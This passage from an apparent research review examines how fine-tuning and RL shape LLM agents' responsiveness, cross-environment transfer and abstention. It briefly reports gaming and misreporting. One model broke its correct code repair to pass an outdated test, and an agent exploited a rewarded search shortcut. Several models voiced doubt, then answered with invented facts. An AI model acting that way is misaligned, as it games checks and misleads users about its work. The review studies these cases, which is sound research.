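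Agents also overlook useful information that nobody planted. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, examined 30 failed attempts by GPT-5-mini on AppWorld and 30 on the household tasks in ALFWorld. In 10 of the AppWorld failures and 20 of the household ones, the agent had already seen the information it needed but acted against it. In another 11 AppWorld failures and 8 household ones, it had never looked for the information. The researchers then added a second agent, which recalled earlier observations or looked up missing facts to check each action that would change the environment. This raised GPT-5-mini's success rate on AppWorld's harder tasks from 42.0% to 62.6% without any training.

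### Narrow and broad fine-tuning

To find out whether training contributes to the problem, Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned Command A Reasoning on different sets of tasks. One set came entirely from AppWorld. Another covered a wide range of command-line work, including a small share of jobs like AppWorld's. For each task, gpt-oss-120b made five attempts, and the researchers kept only the shortest successful one. They used roughly the same amount of training for each set, mixed in the same general examples of tool use, and trained three copies of the model per set. The table shows the average results on AppWorld with the answer planted.

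| Training tasks | Solved, one attempt | Solved at least once in ten | Used the answer, one attempt | Used the answer at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld only | 44.2% | 66.7% | 3.7% | 26.9% |
| Broad terminal work | 34.5% | 69.0% | 6.3% | 41.5% |

The narrowly trained copies were more likely than the broadly trained ones to solve a task on a single attempt but slightly less likely to solve it within ten, a pattern RL often produces in pass@k. The researchers conclude that narrow training reduced the range of solutions the model explored. However, the difference over ten attempts is small and the ranges overlap, with the narrowly trained copies solving between 64.9% and 68.4% of the tasks and the broadly trained ones between 67.3% and 71.9%. The difference in use of the planted answer is more consistent, as every broadly trained copy used it more often than any narrowly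 trained one.

The results on Terminal-Bench have a different explanation. The models trained on AppWorld used the answer in 40.8% of attempts, compared with 50.3% for the broadly trained models, but they also saw it less often, in about 65% of attempts compared with 80%. Once they had seen it, both groups used it a little over 60% of the time. Narrow training seems to have made the models explore an unfamiliar environment less, without making them more likely to ignore what they found.

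Training on one kind of task didn't always reduce use of the planted answer. A third version of Command A, trained only on coding tasks, used the SWE-bench answer in 21.5% of attempts, compared with 14.8% for a model trained on broad terminal work. This comparison used only one copy of each model.

The experiment's main limit is that it varied the breadth of the tasks, not the number of accepted paths. All the training was SFT on successful attempts, with one recorded path per task, so the results can't show what would happen if a grader accepted more paths or if the agents learned by RL. The experiment also lacks a useful baseline from before the task-specific training, because a model trained on the general examples alone solved only 5.1% of Terminal-Bench tasks and 0.2% of AppWorld tasks, too few to compare how it handled a surprise.

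### Three fixes that failed

Engländer and colleagues suggest that recorded expert attempts teach a model to look for particular information and act on it, because the tools in those recordings nearly always return what the expert's plan requires. Their selection rule may have strengthened this effect, since choosing the shortest successful attempt tends to exclude those in which the expert stops to read an unrelated file.

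They tried three changes to SFT:

- They selected attempts that began with curious exploration.
- They removed files partway through an attempt and later put them back, to imitate a changing environment.
- They inserted harmful turns that the agent had to recover from, without training the agent to produce those turns.

None of the changes made agents use the planted answer more often. Lv and colleagues had more success with disturbances in the Beijing sandbox, but mostly on problems that resembled them. Practice with setbacks such as missing files and harmful turns may not prepare an agent to take advantage of good luck.

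### Searching where the object used to be

Agents can also repeat a search from training after the objects have moved. In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a fine-tuned household agent in rooms that resembled its training rooms but had objects in different places. In 84.5% of searches, the agent repeated a pattern from training.

The supplement to *Align While Search* (2026) defines a repeat loosely. A search counted if it covered about a third of the matching training sequence, and going to any cabinet matched going to any other. Cabinets are a sensible place to look for a mug in most kitchens, so some of the repetition may have been reasonable. Bae and colleagues also don't report the same figure for an untrained model.

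Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn’t Believing*, compared household agents with and without training. They counted attempts in which an agent saw something important and then reasoned as if it hadn't, for example by continuing to look for a knife after seeing one on the table. This happened in 20% of failed attempts without training, 77% after SFT and 70% after RL. In successful attempts, the rate never exceeded 10%.

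These figures fit the idea that training makes agents less responsive to what they see, but they don't establish it. Training may have removed many other causes of failure, which would raise the share of failures due to overlooked information even if agents overlooked no more of it than before. When Wang and colleagues added a correct description of the situation to the trained agents' history, success rates on these cases rose. As on Terminal-Bench, the agents could act on the information once someone restated it.

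### Recorded paths that show inspection

The content of a recorded path can matter even when each task has only one path. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had four models solve the same 8,100 command-line tasks, then trained smaller models on each model's successful attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the four on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 69.4%, but a 32-billion-parameter student trained on its successful attempts scored only about 15%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3%, and a student trained on its successful attempts scored 20.6%.

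The researchers attribute this to how often each teacher inspected a file or folder before acting on it. DeepSeek did so before 13.4% of its actions, and Claude before 2.5%. The length of the attempts alone doesn't explain the result, because DeepSeek's shortest successful attempts at a set of hard tasks trained better students than its longest ones.

To test the explanation, Yang and colleagues left DeepSeek's inspections in the recordings but stopped training the student to produce some of them. Excluding inspections of files that the teacher later acted on lowered the student's score from 20.6% to 17.2%. Excluding the same number of other inspections lowered it only to 19.7%. They also told Claude to inspect the environment thoroughly before changing anything. Training the student on the new recordings raised its score from about 15% to 19.5%, and Claude's success rate on the training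 tasks rose from 88.7% to 95.4%.

The students therefore benefited from seeing a teacher look before it acted, even though each recording showed only one way to do the task. Yang and colleagues measured ordinary task success and planted no unexpected answers, so the gain may come from fewer mistaken edits rather than a greater readiness to change plans after a surprise.

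## Transfer from one training environment to another

Most of the agents described so far faced unexpected situations in the environment where they had trained, or in a similar one. Researchers can also test a trained agent in an environment with different tools, rules and goals. The agent should do better there than it would have before training if it learned a general skill, such as planning ahead or searching well, but it may do no better, or even worse, if it learned a procedure suited only to its training environment.

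### Large gains at home, small gains elsewhere

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models in one environment at a time and tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop, an online store; ALFWorld, a household; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it makes Minecraft items by typing commands; and BabyAI, where it picks up objects and opens doors in a simple grid world. All the training used GRPO, with a reward at the end of each attempt.

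The table shows the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model out of 100, averaged over eight attempts per task and rounded to one decimal place.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
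| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised this model's score by an average of 41.5 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.44 points in the other four. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average gains were 50.7 and 3.32 points.

Part of each gain in the training environment came from learning things that have no use elsewhere, such as which commands a household environment accepts, so the gap doesn't prove that the agents had learned rigid procedures. They also hadn't simply memorized their training tasks. When the larger model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

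### The missing list of valid actions

After training on BabyAI, the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25, the worst result in the table. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions, such as "turn left" or "go to red ball 1", at every step. Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to depend on this list. In WebShop, it had to work out the valid actions itself and often failed to produce one.

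This is plausible, but the other scores fit it poorly. TextCraft and ALFWorld don't list the valid actions either, and the larger model did slightly better in both after BabyAI training. The smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.19 to 4.50. Dependence on the list would have to hurt the larger model only in WebShop and the smaller model only in ALFWorld.

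A direct test would be to hide the list in BabyAI or add one to WebShop. If the agent's WebShop score recovered once it had a list, the explanation would be much more convincing. Even then, the habit would have come from the information the environment supplied, not from a grader that accepted only one path.

The damage also depended on what the model had already been trained on. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in WebShop first and BabyAI second, its WebShop score after the BabyAI training was 86.38, almost the same as before.

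### Better and worse searching

Training on SearchQA, by contrast, raised WebShop scores by 18.48 points for the larger model and 7.67 for the smaller one. In one example, the untrained agent pasted the whole shopping request into the store's search box, got a page of irrelevant products and chose one from the wrong category. The agent trained on SearchQA searched for the important details and picked the right item. It had evidently learned something about writing queries and reading results that also helped with shopping.

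The same training lowered the larger model's ALFWorld score by almost 10 points. ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which gives an agent little help in correcting wrong habits.

Household training could also leave an agent searching badly. An agent trained in ALFWorld kept repeating almost the same search on a SearchQA question, got the same results and failed. The agent trained on SearchQA also failed at first, but it made its queries more specific until it found the answer.

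Repeating a search that has already failed fits the definition of rigid procedure-following, but the example doesn't show that household training caused it. The example compares only two trained agents, and the untrained one may have gotten stuck too. Household training lowered the larger model's average SearchQA score by only 1.6 points, so it can't have made searching much worse overall.

Xi and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini sort the failed attempts into eight types. Forgetting or contradicting earlier steps accounted for 4.3% of WebShop failures among agents trained in WebShop and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere. In every environment, more than a tenth of failures came from agents that settled on an answer and stopped checking it. These percentages cover only failed attempts by trained agents, so they don't show whether training made either problem more common.

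### Training in several environments

One remedy is to train an agent in more than one environment. Xi and colleagues trained the larger model on all 20 ordered pairs of environments. It usually kept most of what it had learned in the first environment while it learned the second. For example, after training in WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 86.32 in WebShop and 82.50 in TextCraft, compared with 86.50 and 80.88 when trained in each alone.

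Training in a second environment helped much less in environments the model had never trained in. Averaged over the 20 pairs, scores in the three remaining environments were about 3.8 points above the untrained model's, barely more than the 3.44-point gain after training in one. Results varied widely between pairs: training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the other three scores by an average of 15 points, while training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered them by about 5.

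Training on BabyAI second often hurt performance too. It cut the WebShop score of a model first trained on TextCraft from 38.30 to 23.00, and that of a model first trained on ALFWorld from 34.31 to 25.68. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.63, compared with 25.00 when the order was reversed. The researchers suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it an easier place to start.

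They also trained the model in all five environments, either one after another or with the tasks mixed. The final scores were similar, although the model lost some of its ability in ALFWorld and SearchQA when other training followed. These runs show that one agent can hold five skills at once, but not how it would handle a new environment, since none was held out for testing.

Training on more environments seems to help with unfamiliar tasks. *RLVE* (2025) describes training four models on collections of automatically checked reasoning environments and testing them on 50 others. The results consistently improved as environments were added, but more problems from the same environment were not enough, even though a single environment could generate an unlimited number.

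### Why a box puzzle did less damage than a household

Liu and colleagues asked which properties of an environment help an agent keep its abilities in other environments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and the science laboratory SciWorld, and repeated every run three times. For the main comparison, they first fine-tuned the model, with supervision, on attempts from every environment except Sokoban.

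They measured how much information an environment presents by counting the characters in its states, averaged over 128 attempts. They measured how much planning it needs by the average number of steps per attempt, with a limit of 50, and counted every failed attempt as 50. The last two columns give the change in success rate in percentage points.

| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Change at home | Average change elsewhere |
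|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Training in any one environment lowered the model's average score in the other three, so Sokoban transferred "better" only in that it lowered scores less. On SciWorld's laboratory tasks, the model scored 18.0% before training, 13.0% after training on Sokoban's box puzzles, and 10.0% after training on household tasks. The lower score after household training is surprising because household and laboratory tasks involve similar actions, such as opening containers and moving objects.

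Liu and colleagues attribute this to each environment's demands. In Sokoban, the agent must read the coordinates of every wall, box and target, and plan ahead because a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good. A WebShop agent reads long pages but can mostly go through the products until one matches. An ALFWorld agent needs a plan, but the rooms it reads about are simple. On this account, realism matters less than how much the agent has to read and plan.

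The explanation relies on rough measures. The researchers wrote Sokoban's states as long lists of coordinates because the model had failed to learn from a drawn grid. A drawing of the same six-by-six puzzle needs only 36 symbols, so the character count depends on how the state is written as well as on the puzzle. The measure of planning mostly reflects how often the starting model fails. That model solved about 14% of Sokoban puzzles, and if each failed attempt counted as 50 steps, failures would contribute 43 steps to the average of 44. Four environments are also too few to separate the effects of these two properties from those of the other differences between environments.

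Training on ALFWorld produced the largest gain in the training environment and the largest loss in other environments, so the ALFWorld agent might simply have changed more during training. To check, the researchers trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, until its gain on Sokoban reached 68.4 points. It still did better in WebShop than the ALFWorld agent, with 36.9% against 30.5%. But its SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, so it no longer beat the ALFWorld agent, which scored 10.0%.

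How much training in one environment hurt performance in another depended on whether the model had first gone through the SFT. Without the SFT, Sokoban training cut the model's WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0%, about the same loss as household training caused. After the SFT, Sokoban training lowered it only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The SFT data included the model's own WebShop attempts, even the failed ones, and this protected its ability to shop. But the data left out Sokoban, and the SFT made that skill more fragile. WebShop training lowered the Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0% after the SFT, while without the SFT the score stayed at about 12.5%.

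*lmgame-Bench* (2025) provides separate evidence that training on Sokoban can improve performance on other tasks. After RL on small Sokoban puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 7.0 to 19.1 on WebShop and from 9.0 to 29.5 on one version of a block-stacking problem. Its score on school math hardly changed, and its score on the coding benchmark BIRD fell from 25.0 to 17.5. The benefit therefore seems limited to tasks that involve planning or a series of actions. The model also started with a lower WebShop score than Liu and colleagues' model, so it had more room to improve.

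Sokoban leaves little room for error, since few moves help and some mistakes are permanent, but it isn't strictly a single-path task. The player can often walk around a box in either direction before pushing it, and any sequence that gets the boxes onto the targets wins. The Sokoban results show that an agent can learn something useful from a task this constrained, but not what would happen if a grader accepted only one of the winning sequences.

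### Irrelevant details and written reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested the first part of their explanation by adding irrelevant details to what the agent read in training. The household had extra objects, such as a rusty spoon near the sink. The store had advertisements and unsuitable products, and Sokoban had unreachable objects outside the walls. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same.

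For the model that had gone through SFT, the details raised the average score in other environments by 1.2 points (a relative gain of 7.0%) after ALFWorld training, 4.4 points (33.4%) after WebShop training and 1.3 points (5.7%) after Sokoban training. The details mostly prevented losses, since only one of the nine individual scores ended up above its level before RL. That was the WebShop-trained agent's score in ALFWorld, which rose from 21.9% to 25.8%.

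Some of the effects were larger without the SFT. The details raised the household agent's WebShop score from 15.2% to 23.8% and the Sokoban agent's from 15.0% to 24.8%, though both remained well below the 34.4% the model had scored at the start. But the details lowered the household agent's Sokoban score from 14.0% to 11.2%.

The researchers take this as proof that richer states cause better transfer. After SFT, however, the largest gain came from WebShop, whose pages were already among the longest, while the short household descriptions gave one of the smallest. The details also changed at random from one state to the next, so they added variety as well as length. An agent that can't rely on a page looking the same each time may have to learn which parts of it matter, much as Lin and colleagues' models learned to read command names once the names varied. Adding one fixed paragraph of irrelevant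 text to every state would help to separate the effect of length from that of variety.

Written reasoning had a larger effect. In the main runs, the agent wrote out its thinking before each action, while in other runs it gave only the action. Without reasoning, the household agent gained 51.3 points in its training environment, but it scored 1.0% on WebShop instead of 30.5%. The Sokoban agent improved more in its training environment without reasoning, by 60.7 points compared with 35.7, but its average score in other environments was 14.3% instead of 22.3%. The agents trained without reasoning had apparently learned direct responses that worked well in one environment and badly in others.

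The pattern has exceptions. For example, the store agent scored 12.5% at Sokoban without reasoning and 9.0% with it. Liu and colleagues turned reasoning off in both training and testing, so some of the loss may come from having to act in an unfamiliar place without thinking first, whatever the agent had learned. Testing the starting model without reasoning would show how much.

### Fictional worlds and a rewarded shortcut

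A completely unrealistic environment can still teach a useful skill. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam et al., 2026) trained agents to search an encyclopedia about 1,000 invented people. A program created the family trees and friendships, wrote an article about each person from templates, and generated about 55,000 questions. To find the friend of Alice's parent, for instance, the agent had to look up Alice, then her parent, then the parent's friends. Some questions needed up to seven such links. The reward depended only on the final answer.

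The researchers then tested four small models on six sets of search questions, most of them about the real world. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and for a copy trained on the same number of real questions based on Wikipedia. The score measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Test questions | No training | Real questions | Fictional worlds |
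|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 44.2 | 74.1 | 62.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 29.1 | 71.0 | 65.0 |
| MuSiQue | 24.5 | 51.6 | 47.1 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 23.6 | 43.2 | 40.3 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 15.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| FRAMES | 16.2 | 30.7 | 34.9 |

Training on real questions worked better than training in fictional worlds on the first three tests, which all draw on the same 2018 version of Wikipedia. The two SynthWorlds tests help explain why. They have the same structure, but one replaces the real names and facts with invented ones. The model trained on real questions scored 9.4 points lower on the invented version, which suggests that it had relied partly on remembered facts. The model trained in fictional worlds did about equally well on both, because it had to learn to search when remembered facts about real people couldn't help it in training.

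The number of searches the trained Qwen models made also rose roughly in proportion to the number of links in the question. They did just as well in a newly generated world of the same size, so they hadn't merely memorized the invented families.

After a small change to the questions, the agent learned a much worse habit. Kabra and colleagues wrote a version where half the questions included two or three personal details, such as a hobby, an occupation or a date of birth. When a detail was rare, the agent could often paste the entire question into the search tool and get the right article immediately. It could then answer without working through the links and still earn the full reward.

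Agents trained on this version kept doing the same thing with real questions, where such revealing details are uncommon. In the vast majority of attempts, they first searched for the whole question word for word. When that failed, they almost always reworded the question and searched again.

One test question asked which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". The agent with the shortcut made six nearly identical searches and gave the wrong song. An agent trained on the ordinary questions looked up the performer, Julian Lennon, then searched for the song McCartney had written for him and found "Hey Jude".

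The repeated searches are a clear case of rigid procedure-following, and there is fairly good evidence that the training questions caused them. Both agents started from the same model and trained with the same articles, algorithm and type of reward, and only the questions differed. However, the researchers don't report how often the untrained model pasted whole questions, so training may have strengthened an existing habit instead of creating a new one.

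The grader in this experiment accepted any path to the right answer. The agent became rigid because one easy path worked often enough in training that it rarely needed another. A grader that required a separate search for each link would have blocked the shortcut, but it would also have rejected any better method the researchers hadn't thought of.

### What the agents had to work out

Search training had almost opposite effects in two of these studies. Xi and colleagues' agent, trained on SearchQA, learned to stop pasting whole requests into the search box, while Kabra and colleagues' agent, trained on the questions with rare details, learned to paste in every question. Neither reward prescribed how to search. The difference seems to depend on whether the training questions made the agent break a request into parts.

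Sokoban and the fictional encyclopedia look nothing like the tasks they helped with, but they gave the agent practice in a skill those tasks also needed. BabyAI supplied a list of actions that the agent would otherwise have had to work out. If Xi and colleagues are right about the list, BabyAI has the same kind of problem as the search shortcut, because both environments removed the need for a skill.

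Household training raised the WebShop scores of both of Xi and colleagues' models but lowered the score of Liu and colleagues' model. Liu and colleagues' model had already practiced shopping, so it had more shopping skill to lose. It also had a list of valid actions in all four environments, so relying on one would not have hurt its scores in those tests. Researchers set up the same household or store in different ways, so an environment's name is a poor guide to what an agent learns there.

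Training on more demanding tasks can improve an agent's performance on quite different work. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 long office tasks, such as reconciling records spread across several files. The reward was the fraction of criteria that the final state met, whatever path the agent took. The training included no programming, yet the model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

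The trained model also ran the software's tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5% before training, and its repairs added about a quarter as many lines of code as the original model's. In one task, the original model wrote a correct repair, then broke it to satisfy an outdated test. The trained model encountered the same conflict but kept the behavior the task asked for.

This seems to be better evidence of judgment than a higher score is, but Ritchie and colleagues chose such examples from tasks that only the trained model had solved. Before RL, the model was also trained with SFT on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, so it may have copied some of its better habits from those attempts. The researchers did only one training run and didn't test which features of the office tasks mattered.

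### An experiment that varies the accepted paths

None of these studies varied the number of paths that a grader accepted. Doing so would require tasks with at least two working methods and a grader that accepts both. Kabra and colleagues' approach suits this well, because a program that builds a task from rules can also list the valid ways to complete it.

Suppose a program generates thousands of fictional shops, each with its own products, policies and tool names. In every shop, the agent can refund a customer directly or by registering a return. The documentation explains both methods and calls one the usual method. Three copies of the same model then train on the same shops with different graders.

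| Grader | Usual method works | Other method works | Refund fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any method | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random | 1 half the time | 1 half the time | 0 |

The random grader is needed because a strict grader both favors one method and rewards fewer attempts. If the model initially succeeds in 60% of attempts and uses both methods equally often, the any-method grader rewards 60% of its attempts and the strict grader only 30%. A difference between the copies trained with these two graders could therefore come from the amount of reward. The random grader also rewards 30% but doesn't favor either method. Researchers would have to adjust its rate during training to match the strict grader's.

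Each grader would need two sets of shops, one where the direct refund is always the usual method and one where the usual method varies. This would separate the effect of a strict grader from the effect of uniform tasks, which earlier experiments rarely did. Researchers would also need to repeat each of the six runs with several random seeds, since copies with the same ordinary score can behave differently under stress.

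The tests could use the three situations from the kettle example: a broken refund tool, a refund that a colleague has already issued, and a customer who bought two kettles. Researchers should also run the untrained model on the same tests, along with ordinary refunds that need no change of plan. They would count how often each copy repeats a failed call, switches methods, asks a necessary question or asks a needless one. They could then test all the copies in another environment, such as WebShop, to see whether any habits carried over.

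An agent's predictions could also show whether it had noticed the problem. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) includes a Sokoban prompt in which the agent writes out the current grid and predicts the grid after its moves. A support agent could similarly describe the state of the order and predict the result of its next call. If it predicted that the broken tool would work, it had missed or misunderstood the error. If it predicted another failure and called the tool anyway, it had noticed the problem but not acted on it.

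If strict grading causes rigidity by itself, the strict-grader copy should call the broken tool more often than the random-grader copy, even when the usual method varied between shops. If the main cause is that the tasks are all alike, all three copies trained on unvarying shops should do worse than those trained on varied ones. The any-method copy might still settle on one method, as GRPO often makes models do, so researchers would need to record which methods each copy kept using on ordinary refunds.

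A copy trained by the strict grader might reasonably have learned that the shop forbids the other method, because using it never earned a reward. The documentation in the broken-tool test should therefore state that either method is allowed. If the agent reads this and keeps calling the broken tool, obedience to a shop rule can't explain its behavior.

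## Measuring and training judgment directly

An agent whose training tasks all had solutions has never earned a reward for asking a question or giving up. Suppose it must choose one of 20 settings and can't tell which is right. A guess earns an average reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" earns 0, so RL reinforces guessing. The same habit could lead a support agent to refund one of the customer's two kettles without asking which. In the Beijing sandbox, agents trained only on solvable questions rarely refused the impossible ones.

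Researchers use the word *abstention* for any reply that withholds a definite answer, such as admitting ignorance, asking for clarification or pointing out what is missing. They have mostly studied it with written questions, because it is easy to remove a necessary fact from them.

### Questions with no definite answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. In one question, a dog's owner gives a dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to use, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. The researchers also made math and science problems unanswerable by deleting the facts that came before the final question.

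Two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from, even on math and science. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing a missing fact.

The 24% figure doesn't measure the effect of RL directly. Both reasoning models were trained with SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek trained R1 with RL, so the two models may have copied habits R1 learned from RL, but the SFT itself could also have caused the drop.

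Tülu 3 is a better test because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention mostly improved during SFT and the preference training that followed, then fell in the last stage, RL on math problems and instructions that a program could check. But for questions that lacked a key detail, the sharp drop came during SFT. They suspect that the training data contained too few such questions. If so, a lack of examples can cause the problem even without RL.

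Newer models show the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The reasoning versions had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. They needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but they kept reasoning afterward. The two versions of a model can differ in training data as well as training method, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL either.

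More reasoning at the time of use can also worsen judgment. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests models on robot instructions, some of which refer to objects that aren't there. GPT 5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning effort.

### Adding unsolvable problems to RL

In a cleaner experiment, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) changed only a tenth of the training problems. For *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, they trained four models by RL on about 40,000 competition math problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model refused 30% of a set of unsolvable word problems. After training on solvable problems alone, it refused 8%.

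The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable versions, for example by deleting a condition. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem or for "I don't know" on an unsolvable one, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results of training on solvable problems alone, followed by the results of training on the mix.

| Model | Refused unsolvable word problems | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Solved AMC23 problems |
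|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models learned to refuse unsolvable problems, but their scores fell by 3 to 8 points on AMC23 and by at most 5 points on the other math tests. The starting models, algorithm and amount of data were the same, so the likely cause is the added problems and the reward for refusing them. The grader didn't become more permissive, since it still accepted exactly one reply to each unsolvable problem.

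The smallest model hardly changed on math until unsolvable problems made up 30% of its training. It almost never answered "I don't know" to begin with, so RL may have had too few refusals to reinforce.

The result for factual questions is less convincing than it looks, because Shi and colleagues tested the models on factual questions that have no answer but not on comparable ones that do. A model that had learned to refuse every factual question would score 100%. The math scores rule out blanket refusal only for math.

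Tsvilodub and colleagues repeated the remedy on four newer reasoning models, using a training set in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. A reward for correct replies alone, with abstention counting as correct on those questions, improved abstention and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only about 2 points. They also tried a reward that discourages pointless reasoning:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

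Here *correct* is 1 or 0, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the first sentence that mentions missing information. If the model first mentions the gap in sentence 5 and abstains after sentence 20, it earns 0.625. If it abstains after sentence 6, it earns about 0.92. This reward shortened the reasoning by 44% on average and lowered accuracy by about 3 points, while an ordinary length penalty lowered it by 9. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by roughly 15 points.

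### Asking a person for missing facts

An agent usually has to start work before it can tell that something is missing. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation in 150 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database questions from the BIRD benchmark. In most tasks, annotators planted three to five *blockers*, gaps in the information that prevent a correct solution. About 42% are missing facts, such as how many seconds count as a "quick" pit stop in a racing database. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions. The agent can't find or reliably guess the answers, but it can ask a simulated colleague.

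A language model plays the colleague. It compares each question with the list of blockers and returns either the missing fact or the words "irrelevant question". Agents find the gaps mostly by exploring. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that are relevant, with recall, the share of blockers the agent resolves.

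Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has 80% recall but 8% precision, and scores 14.5%. An agent that resolves the same four with four questions scores 89%. The score therefore penalizes needless questions, as a fair test of judgment must.

The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts, first with all the facts supplied and then with the option to ask.

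| Model | Database: all facts | Database: must ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Coding: all facts | Coding: must ask | Coding: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |

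The drop is large partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in only about 13% of attempts. Ask-F1 better measures how well the models ask questions, and it also shows that they fail in different ways. The GPT models in the table asked fewer than two questions per task on average. Opus asked 4.7 on coding tasks, but only about a quarter of them were relevant.

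Noticing a problem also did not always lead models to act on it. In a review of failed database attempts, Opus sometimes recognized that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, even when it could have asked. The models in the Beijing sandbox and *AbstentionBench* also wrote down their doubts and then answered.

These scores can change quickly between versions of a model. GPT-5.4 solved 1% of the coding tasks when it had to ask, and GPT-5.5 solved 32%. GPT-5.5's recall on those tasks was 55%, about twice GPT-5.4's. The benchmark doesn't show what changed in training between the two versions.

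### A reward for relevant questions

Trinh and colleagues also used RL to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to ask better questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of an attempt, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of blockers it had resolved, but no reward for finishing the task.

One copy trained on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, and both were then tested on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all rose on the kind of task used in training. Each copy also improved on the other kind, but by less. Precision rose along with recall, so the agents hadn't simply learned to ask more questions.

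The researchers conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. The transfer supports this, but both kinds of task used the same colleague, harness and reward. Every task also contained blockers, so the model could have learned that there is always something to ask about, and the test wouldn't have revealed this. Adding tasks with no blockers would show whether the model also avoids asking when it has no need to.

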